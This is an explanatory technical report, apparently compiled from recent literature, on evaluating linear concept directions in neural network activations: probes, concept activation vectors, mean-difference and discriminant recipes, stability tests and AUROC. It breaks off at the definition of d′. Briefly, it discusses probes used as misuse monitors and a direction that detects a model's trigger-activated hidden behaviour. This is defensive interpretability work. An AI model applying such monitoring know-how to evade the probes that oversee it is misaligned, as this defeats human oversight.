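# Evaluating linear concept representations in neural network layers: separation metrics and encoding quality

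## Concept directions and what it means for one to capture a concept

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which transforms one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is the *activation vector* of that input at that layer. It has one entry per neuron, often thousands of them, and the entries aren't labeled with what they represent. To find out whether a network registers a concept, such as toxicity in a comment filter or dogs in an image classifier, researchers usually look for a direction. This is a fixed vector in the space of possible activation vectors, along which inputs with the concept lie further out than inputs without it. A few dozen examples can be enough to find such a vector, but it is much harder to establish that the vector represents the concept.

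### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Most networks produce several activation vectors per input at each layer. A language model computes one for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), and an image network computes one for each patch of the image. An analyst can join the patch vectors into one long vector, average them, or treat each patch separately. Schwalbe (2022), in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, points out that labels for whole images make it hard to locate a concept in the picture, whereas analyzing each patch separately gives its position directly.

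Today's language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer the vector that researchers usually read is the *residual stream*. A standard transformer layer has two components: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

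$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Applied repeatedly, it makes the stream at any layer equal to the token's starting vector plus everything that the components have added so far. The vector therefore has the same length at every depth, so a researcher can search for a concept at every layer in the same way. And a score that is linear in the stream splits into one term per component, which makes it possible to trace the score back to its causes.

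### The linear representation hypothesis

Early interpretability work looked for neurons that each represent a single concept, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues give another reason to look beyond single neurons. No operation in the residual stream acts on the coordinates one at a time, so a concept may lie along any direction, not just along a coordinate.

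The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds for a concept, the length of an activation vector's projection onto its direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", suggesting that a single vector represents gender.

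*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they add along a spiral, and no single direction reproduces either shape. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformers but accepts that directions approximate some features well.

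The weak version cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every such claim. Their example is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used its activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. So a poor result may mean only that the researcher defined the concept in the wrong terms.

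### The concept score and the concept activation vector

Given a direction, the *concept score* of an input is the dot product of its activation vector with that direction, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. In a layer with three neurons and a "dog" direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8), a photograph with activations (2, 5, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A photograph with activations (1, 5, −2) scores 0.6 + 0 − 1.6 = −1.0. The 5 is the largest number in both vectors but doesn't affect either score, because the direction has a zero there. A third photograph, with activations (0, −3, 2.5), also scores 2.0, although its vector is very different from the first. A score is meaningful only when compared with other scores or a threshold.

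In text, each token gets its own score, and the analyst has to combine them. If three tokens score 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, their average is 0.5 and their maximum is 2.0. A toxic word in a long, polite message will barely change the average score.

In vision research, the standard form of such a direction is the *concept activation vector* (CAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The analyst runs photographs of, say, striped objects and a set of random photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds a hyperplane that separates the striped examples from the random ones. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that hyperplane, which in practice is the classifier's weight vector. The method does not require retraining the network, and the concept need not be among the network's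 output labels.

Kim and colleagues wanted the vector mainly to measure, using the model's gradient, how sensitive a prediction such as "zebra" is to stripes. They recognized that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and rejected any concept whose sensitivity scores were inconsistent.

Language model researchers train the same kind of classifier, which they call a *linear probe*, but they also compute directions in other ways. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini model and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages the concept scores of all the tokens at a middle layer, and the system can step in when the average passes a threshold. The probe needs almost no extra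 computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Google has deployed misuse probes that draw on this work.

The concepts can also be subtler than misuse. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, which makes the model, the researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories whose characters feel each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations, and named the resulting patterns "emotion vectors".

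### Decodable, aligned, used

"Layer 20 encodes toxicity" can mean three things. It may mean that toxicity is *decodable*, so that a probe can predict the label from the layer's activations on examples it has not seen before. It may mean that a particular direction is *aligned* with toxicity, so that its score responds to toxicity and not to something that tends to accompany it, such as swearing. Or it may mean that the model *uses* the direction, so that changing the activations along it changes what the model does. Lee and colleagues describe the difference between decodability and use as the difference between how a representation forms, from input to activations, and how it is used, from activations to output; a probe tests only how it forms.

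Suppose a city has a network that counts the people in photographs, and an analyst asks whether it also represents dogs. She collects 200 photographs with dogs, mostly from parks, and 200 without, mostly from indoors. Her probe classifies 95 per cent of the held-out photographs correctly, so "dog" is decodable on these photographs. But the probe's direction tracks grass, so an empty lawn scores high and a dog asleep on a sofa scores low. When she removes the direction from the activations, the count of people stays the same, because it never depended on grass or dogs.

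*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) reports a real case of the same kind. The researchers studied a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and trained a probe on an early layer to predict how much of the task remained. The probe reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect prediction. When they changed the object in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, but kept the images the same, the probe's output hardly moved. It was therefore probably relying on vision and not on progress at the instructed task. They also shifted the activations along the probe's direction so that it would predict less of the task remaining. The outputs of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from a later point in the task. This last test covers only one direction at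 one layer, and the model may well track progress in some other form.

High accuracy does not establish that a direction is aligned with a concept. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with restaurant reviews. Let T be 1 when a review praises the service and 0 when it does not, and let N be the same for the food. Compare a pure score, T, with a mixed score, T + 0.5N. The mixed score is 1 or 1.5 for every review that praises the service and 0 or 0.5 for every other review. Both scores therefore rank all the positives above all the negatives, which gives them a perfect AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. But changing only whether a review praises the food changes the mixed score by 0.5 and leaves the pure score the same. Klein also trained probes on real reviews in which opinions of the food and the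 service mostly agreed. For some of these probes, editing only the food sentence moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that a concept an auditor might test for, such as patient sex or an imaging artifact, can be decodable from a layer without the model ever relying on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared decodability with influence on the output for a probe that reads truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations down into thousands of simpler features and ranked these twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe had some relevance to the model's behaviour, but most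 of the features that best matched its direction were not among those that most affected the answer.

A network can also use a direction that isn't aligned with the concept it is named after. If the city's network labelled photographs as "park" or "not park", removing the supposed dog direction would change its output, and the analyst might conclude that the network recognises parks by their dogs. The direction would still be misnamed, even though the intervention correctly showed that the network uses it.

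### Encoding and encoding quality

In this report, an *encoding* is the full procedure for turning an input into a concept score: which layer and tokens to read, how to pool the tokens, and how to compute the direction. Small changes to it can matter a great deal without affecting accuracy much. Klein compared 70 encodings that distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses'. On one model, 65 of them were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC. When Klein changed only the gender of the person in the biography, the scores from those 65 shifted by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the encoding.

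*Encoding quality* is how well a direction represents the concept itself: whether it responds to the concept in individual cases, for the right reason, and in a form that the model uses. The field has no agreed measure of it. Schwalbe uses the probe's predictive performance as a proxy for how well a layer encodes a concept, as do many other studies. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, consider accuracy unreliable for this purpose because it can reveal that a probe has found nothing, but not that it has found a correlate instead of the concept. They call what accuracy misses *concept alignment*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists the CAV method among those with no evaluation at all of whether their directions are good. That is a little harsh, since Kim and colleagues did sort images by their similarity to each CAV and inspect the results, but visual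 inspection gives no number to compare across layers or methods.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) argue in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* that what makes a good concept subspace (the space spanned by one or more directions) may depend on the question being asked. They use four measures. Retention is how well a classifier reads the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is how well it reads the concept outside. Purity is how badly a classifier reads some other concept inside the subspace, and interference is how much harder that other concept is to read once the subspace is removed.

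Logistic regression and LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, were both used to find a gender subspace in BERT, an older language model. Each subspace retained all the information about gender that a linear classifier could find in the full activations. But a good deal of that information also remained outside the logistic regression subspace, while very little remained outside the LEACE one. So there may be several gender directions rather than one, and measuring only retention cannot distinguish between them.

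How much of this an evaluator has to establish depends on what the direction is for. Barez and colleagues describe a language model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and a simple direction that detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99 per cent. They argue that this is enough for detection, because a detector does not have to rely on the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Claims about how the model reaches its answers, and attempts to control the model through the direction, need evidence that the model uses the direction. A detector still has to work on inputs unlike its training examples, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones.

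Evaluation starts with the steps that take the least work. The evaluator first computes directions from labelled examples, at several layers and by more than one method. She then measures how well each direction separates new examples with the concept from those without it, which quickly rules out the weakest candidates. Next, she runs controls to check whether a correlate could explain the separation. After that, she inspects single inputs to see what in each one produced its score, and then intervenes on the activations to see whether the model's output depends on the direction. She chooses the layer and encoding last, because the ones with the best separation may not be the right ones. When Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained their robot probe at layer 10 with swapped instructions among the examples, its R² fell from 0.95 to 0.33, but it began to respond to the robot's instructions.

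## Choosing examples and computing the direction

A direction can reflect only the contrasts in the examples used to compute it, as the retrained robot probe illustrates, so an evaluator chooses the examples first. The evaluator then decides which activations to read, how to combine them, and which method to use to turn them into a vector. Two reasonable methods can produce very different vectors from the same examples.

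### Positives and negatives

Computing a concept's direction requires *positives*, examples that contain the concept, and *negatives*, examples that don't. The choice of negatives affects the direction as much as the choice of positives. Comparing photos of dogs with random photos may give a direction that responds to any animal, whereas comparing them with photos of cats gives one that ignores shared features such as fur and four legs.

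Sofroniew and colleagues computed each emotion vector relative to the average of all the other emotions. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Stories to Features* that most emotions on such a list are unpleasant, so a "calm" vector computed this way largely measures pleasantness, and that it shifts whenever the list changes. They instead pair every concept with an opposite, such as "anxious" for "calm", and treat the direction as representing the pair.

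They also use *matched pairs*, in which the positive and negative examples are alike in everything but the concept. For each of 1,036 concept pairs relevant to AI safety, they wrote a short description of the contrast. A language model then devised a setup and wrote two stories from it, one for each side. This gave 1,000 stories per side, spread over five languages, ten genres and two writer models, for about $500 in total. Because the two stories share characters and a premise, most of what they have in common cancels when the analyst subtracts one set of activations from the other.

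Differences in vocabulary between the two sides of a concept pair do not cancel out when the direction is computed. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the matching stories about hiding one. A scorer that used only word frequencies separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. To test how much the directions depended on such words, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten concept pairs, replaced the 60 most distinctive words of each with neutral nouns like "thing" and "place", and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The other two were "universalism" at 0.91 and "utilitarian push" at 0.78, while replacing randomly chosen words never lowered the similarity below 0.98. So a handful of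 words rarely determines the direction, although ten pairs are a small sample and the replacements left most of the wording intact.

Computing a stable direction takes more examples than computing one that separates the concept from other inputs. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of photographs per concept in three image networks and recommend at least 60, because beyond that number the directions reliably separated concept images from random ones. With 8 stories per side, the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues separated new stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors computed from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

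### Which activations, and which tokens

The last convolutional stage of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers at each of 7 × 7 positions. Joining these vectors gives 100,352 numbers. A direction in that space has separate weights for each position, so a dog in the left corner can score differently from a dog in the right corner. Averaging over the positions leaves 2,048 numbers and discards the location.

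In a language model the analyst can read the output of a single attention module or MLP instead of the residual stream, and must decide which tokens count. There are four common ways to pool them:

- *Last token.* The analyst reads only the final position, where the model has seen the whole text. This works best when the text ends with a prompt that calls for a judgement. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a set of experiments on how pleasant a described event is, wrapped every sentence in a prompt ending "The amount of happiness in the scenario is". Its authors call this step crucial for good separation.
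- *Mean.* Averaging over all tokens suits concepts that pervade a text, such as tone. Scherbakov and colleagues average over each story but skip its first 50 tokens.
- *Maximum.* This catches a concept that appears in a single word, but longer texts have more chances to produce a high score by accident.
- *Learned attention.* Training decides how much each token counts.

For learned attention, let $h_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$. The probe learns a vector $q$ that picks out relevant tokens, a number $p$ that favours early or late positions, and a concept direction $v$:

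$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot h_t + p\,t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q\cdot h_s + p\,s}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(v\cdot h_t).$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ sum to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the tokens' concept scores. An evaluator must now check two vectors, since $v$ may be well aligned while $q$ gives high weight to the wrong tokens.

The research group EleutherAI compared last-token, mean and attention probes on two small Gemma models. Mean probes did better than last-token probes on one collection of text-classification datasets and worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly did better than mean probes on the first collection. They weren't clearly better than last-token probes on the second, even though a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, so the extra flexibility evidently made training harder. Attention probes can also be inspected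 to see which tokens they weight most. On a dataset of biographies, one probe put most of its weight on gendered words.

The pooling method used to compute a direction can differ from the one used to score new text. When Scherbakov and colleagues searched real conversations for their concepts, they ranked each text by a weighted sum of its 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentile token scores. This sum lies between a mean and a maximum, and a short, high-scoring passage raises a text's rank.

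The text around an example also affects the vector. The same group presented each story in five formats, for example as plain text or as an assistant's reply. The average cosine similarity between vectors from two formats ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across three models. Vectors for concepts about how a reply is put together, such as verbosity, changed the most, while those for emotional and moral concepts, such as comforting versus tormenting, hardly changed.

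### A layer with two coordinates

A layer with two coordinates can show how the recipes differ. Suppose inputs without the concept have average activations (0, 0) and inputs with it have average activations (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, perhaps because both respond to the brightness of a photograph. Only coordinate 1 responds to the concept, so the two groups can't be told apart from coordinate 2 alone.

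### Difference of means and the linear discriminant

The simplest recipe subtracts the average activation of the negatives, $\mu_-$, from that of the positives, $\mu_+$:

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

In the example, this *difference of means* is (1, 0). Using it as the concept's direction assumes that other differences among the inputs average out between the two groups. It is easy to estimate because it doesn't depend on how widely the activations spread in each direction, but for the same reason it may not be the best detector.

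A *linear discriminant* corrects for the spread. Let $S$ be the within-class covariance, the matrix that records how much each coordinate varies inside a group and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Then

$$w = S^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

In the example,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

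Although coordinate 2 carries no information about the concept by itself, the discriminant gives it a large negative weight because it indicates how much of coordinate 1 is brightness. For example, a bright photograph without a dog might have activations (1.5, 1.5). Its difference-of-means score is 1.5, above the dog photographs' average of 1. Its discriminant score is 1.5 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.3, below the midpoint of 0.5 between the groups, so the discriminant classifies it correctly. Subtracting the brightness increases the distance between the group averages from 1 to 1.67 standard deviations.

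*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states that no other score has a higher AUROC than this one if the activations in both groups follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with the same covariance.

$S$ is hard to estimate. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions it has more than 8 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before inverting. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, uses $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, which does little more than make the inversion possible. Larger values move the result towards the difference of means. In the two-coordinate layer, $\lambda = 1$ gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.4), and a very large $\lambda$ gives (1, 0).

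Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a poor estimate of $S$ can make a discriminant less accurate than the difference of means. They computed directions in eight image networks from 60 concept images and 60 random ones, using both a standard discriminant and a method equivalent to the difference of means. In RegNetY, whose layers averaged almost 1.9 million dimensions, the discriminant classified 63 per cent of new images correctly and the mean-based direction 97 per cent. In ViT-B/16, a smaller network, the discriminant was more accurate, at 89 per cent compared with 83. The extra information in the covariance can therefore help if the analyst can estimate it.

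### Trained classifiers

A linear probe reaches its direction by optimization. With activation vectors $a_i$ and labels $t_i$ equal to +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, *logistic regression* finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-t_i (w\cdot a_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes wrong or low-confidence predictions, and the second keeps the weights small. The method assumes that the log-odds that the concept is present rise in proportion to the concept score. A *support vector machine* (SVM), the usual choice for CAVs, replaces the logarithm with $\max(0,\, 1 - t_i(w\cdot a_i + b))$. Examples well on the right side of the boundary then add nothing to the sum, so only those near the boundary or on the wrong side affect the direction.

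With enough data from the two-coordinate layer, logistic regression would also find a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), but real evaluations seldom have enough data. When the dimensions outnumber the examples, many directions separate the training set perfectly, and logistic regression with a small penalty tends towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) plots a classifier's loss as its direction is rotated away from the optimum, and the loss stays low over a considerable angle. The plots use only two and three dimensions, but they help explain why probes with nearly equal accuracy can point in different directions.

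How closely a probe's direction matches the difference of means varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two in a Llama model and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the positive and negative examples overlapped more. In the experiments on the utility dataset, the probe's direction had a low cosine with the directions from all the other recipes. It classified best, at about 83 per cent, but at later layers it steered the model's output less well than most other directions.

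Data preparation also affects trained classifiers. Analysts often standardize the activations before training, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that no coordinate dominates. They must then divide the classifier's weights by the same standard deviations before comparing it with a direction computed from raw activations.

### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

Some recipes find directions without labels and need labels only to pick the right one or to orient it. The *first principal component* is the unit vector along which the activations vary most:

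$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} v^\top \Sigma\, v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the activations, positives and negatives together. This works only if the concept is the largest source of variation. In the two-coordinate layer it isn't. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first component is proportional to (1, 0.86), which mostly measures brightness.

Matched pairs help because the analyst can take the principal component of the differences within pairs, which cancels the properties that both examples share. The order of subtraction must vary at random from pair to pair, because standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average. If every difference were positive minus negative, that step would remove the contrast the analyst is looking for.

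A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that an analyst trains to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, its $j$-th unit, or *latent*, takes the value

$$f_j = \max(0,\; e_j\cdot h + c_j), \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

is the reconstruction. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most latents at zero. The analyst then looks for a latent that is active on the positives and silent on the negatives, and uses its output vector $d_j$ as the concept direction. This assumes that the dictionary contains an entry for the concept. Choosing the best of thousands of latents also makes lucky matches likely, so the choice needs checking on new examples. Scherbakov and colleagues cite several studies in which these latents did worse than simple baselines, and they prefer the difference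 of means for concepts that an analyst can name in advance.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the problem of the misleading second coordinate before machine learning researchers did. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) consider two sensors on a patient's head. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, with weights (1, −1). Someone who read those weights as a map would conclude that both sensors pick up the brain signal. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place.

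A *filter* is a vector that extracts a signal from measurements, and its weights include those needed to cancel noise. A *pattern* is a vector that describes how the signal appears in the measurements. Trained classifiers and linear discriminants produce filters, while the difference of means is a pattern. In a sparse autoencoder, the vector $e_j$ that detects the feature acts as a filter, and the vector $d_j$ that writes it back into the reconstruction acts as a pattern.

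For linear models, Haufe and colleagues show how to convert a filter into its pattern: multiply by the covariance of the data. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes*, which applies the method to find the brain areas behind a speech decoder, writes out the general formula. For a single direction it reduces to

$$a = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)}.$$

Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the concept score, so the pattern records which coordinates rise and fall with the score. In the two-coordinate layer, multiplying the discriminant direction by the within-class covariance gives

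$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is proportional to (1, 0). Using the covariance of all the data gives the same direction. The filter has cancelled the brightness so thoroughly that its score no longer varies with coordinate 2 at all.

A filter's direction also depends on the scale of each coordinate. If the network represented coordinate 1 on a scale ten times larger, the difference of means would be (10, 0) and would still point along coordinate 1. The discriminant would be proportional to (1, −8) and point almost entirely along coordinate 2, but its classifications would not change.

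### What pattern-based vectors changed in image networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept activation vectors. They define the pattern by predicting the activations from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. In the least-squares solution, each coordinate of the pattern is the covariance of that activation coordinate with the label, divided by the label's variance. For a 0/1 label with a share $p$ of positives, the covariance is $p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the pattern equals the difference of means.

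To test this, they needed concepts whose true direction they knew, so they inserted their own. They put a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma photographs in a skin-cancer dataset, and brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays from one age group in a bone-age dataset. A third dataset contained synthetic birds in ten classes, each depending on a single body part. They could then produce an image with and without the concept and use the difference between the two activation vectors as the true direction for that image. In VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, the pattern had a higher average cosine with these true directions than an SVM's weight vector did, at every layer and on all three datasets. The SVM separated the images better, as the theory predicts. Scaling the activations beforehand improved the SVM's alignment, but it remained lower than the pattern's.

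The pattern's better alignment improved its results on Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test in two of three networks. The test measures the share of concept images for which a small step along the direction raises the score of a class. A share of 0.5 means no influence. In the bird dataset, each class depends on one body part by design, so the share should be as far from 0.5 as possible. The pattern reached the maximum distance in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the vectors from four types of linear classifier did not. In ResNet18, every vector reached it.

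Pahde and colleagues then retrained the skin-cancer networks with a penalty for relying on the timestamp direction and measured how much of each prediction still depended on the timestamp region.

| Network | Before retraining | Retrained with classifier directions | Retrained with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.62 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.26 |
| ResNet18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

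Most of the improvement was in VGG16. In ResNet18, the pattern raised accuracy on timestamped images from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best classifier direction. But it lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, a drop that the classifier directions mostly avoided.

These results have two limits. First, the true direction in this experiment is itself a difference between activations, which gives an advantage to methods that average differences. Such a difference is the right benchmark for how the concept appears in a layer, but it doesn't settle which direction later layers use. Second, the pattern filters out only noise that is unrelated to the label. If the dog photographs were also brighter on average, the difference of means in the two-coordinate layer might be (1, 0.5), which points partly toward brightness. Pahde and colleagues leave such correlated concepts to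 future work, and recommend classifier weights when the task is only to detect whether a concept is present.

### Checking that the direction is stable

Before interpreting a direction, an evaluator should check that other examples give a similar one. In a *split-half test*, she randomly divides the examples into two halves, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine between the two directions, repeating this over many splits. Unrelated directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.3 indicates some shared signal. Related examples should stay in the same half, because a topic that appears in both halves would make the directions agree for reasons unrelated to the concept.

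*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its examples into halves by topic and measured how well the directions computed from each half agreed. In one model, with English text and last-token pooling, agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for probe weights. With mean pooling, it was 0.72 and 0.18. For Yoruba with last-token pooling, neither method gave a reproducible direction (0.11 and −0.02). The comparison used one layer per case and did not search for layers that would suit the probe better.

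Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar gap in image networks. They computed directions using 30 different sets of random images, and the average cosine similarity between those directions was 0.60 to 0.83 for the mean-based recipe and 0.22 to 0.45 for SVMs. This comparison favours the mean-based recipe because only the random images changed, whereas a split-half test also changes the concept images.

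A simple model of sampling noise links stability to the number of examples. If each estimated vector is the true difference plus independent noise, the cosine between two vectors computed from $n$ examples per side is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n},$$

where $c$ measures how noisy a single example is relative to the size of the difference. Take the middle of the range that Scherbakov and colleagues found with 8 stories, a cosine of 0.43. That gives $c \approx 10.6$, and the formula then predicts 0.92 for 128 stories, which is what they measured. An evaluator can use a small pilot in the same way to estimate how many examples she will need. Concepts differ a good deal in this respect. Pairs whose two sides use similar words, such as truthfulness and lying, were among the slowest to settle.

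Matched pairs reduce the noise. The figures for 8 and 128 stories come from positives and negatives drawn independently. When Scherbakov and colleagues paired each story with its counterpart, vectors from two separate halves of 500 stories per side had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, which implies a $c$ of about 2.8. Matching seems to have reduced the noise as much as using nearly four times as many stories would have.

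Agreement between random halves measures only sampling noise, so a direction can be reproducible to two decimal places and still depend noticeably on who wrote the examples. The two writer models each contributed 500 stories per side, and vectors from one writer's stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87 with vectors from the other's. Each writer's vectors still classified the other's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993.

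Scherbakov and colleagues had 1,036 vectors in one model, so they could also test whether neighbouring concepts have distinct directions. In Qwen3-8B, the closest vectors to "warmth versus coldness" included "empathy versus indifference", with a cosine of 0.943, "emotional availability versus withdrawal" (0.887) and "care versus harm" (0.850). The median cosine with all the other concepts was 0.163. A cosine of 0.943 corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees, while two estimates of the same concept's direction, each from half the sample, typically differ by about 6 degrees. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in the direction, with both measured as the sine of the angle.

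The vectors for warmth and empathy estimate different things, but they are close enough that a text full of empathy will also score high on warmth. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated concept.

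## Measuring how well a layer separates the concept

Once the evaluator has a stable direction, she scores new examples along it and measures how far the positives' scores lie from the negatives'. Researchers use many *separation metrics*, and two of them can rank the same layers differently. Some describe the scores along one direction. Others describe the whole cloud of activation vectors without using a direction, so they don't measure how well a particular direction separates the concept.

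### Accuracy, AUROC and rare concepts

*Held-out accuracy* is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly, measured on examples that were not used to compute the direction. It depends on the threshold the analyst sets for a positive label and on the mix of examples. If 1 per cent of messages are toxic, a classifier that labels every message non-toxic is 99 per cent accurate, so evaluators usually test on equal numbers of positives and negatives. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a probe's accuracy varies with the penalty on its weights, the optimizer, when training stops and how the analyst splits the data.

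AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, so it needs no threshold. If the positives score 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 and the negatives 1.0, 0.1 and −0.5, the positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the direction points the wrong way. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't change if the scale is stretched or if a gap that already separates the groups widens. AUROC is also unreliable when more of the concept doesn't mean a higher score. If the positives lie at both ends of the scale and the negatives in the middle, the AUROC can be 0.5 even though two thresholds would separate the groups perfectly.

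A balanced test set gives a misleading picture of a detector for a rare concept. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of toxic messages and 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that 100 of 10,000 messages are toxic. It flags 90 toxic messages and 495 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct. On a balanced set, 95 per cent would be. For a detection rate $t$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of positives, the precision is

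$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it can't reveal the problem. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, this detector has an AUROC of 0.98, but raising its threshold until half the flags are correct would cut the detection rate from 90 to about 68 per cent. For a monitor, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate its users can tolerate is therefore more informative than the AUROC.

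### d′ and Fisher's criterion

The *discriminability index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the average scores of the two groups in units of their standard deviation. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average scores and $v_+$ and $v_-$ their variances,

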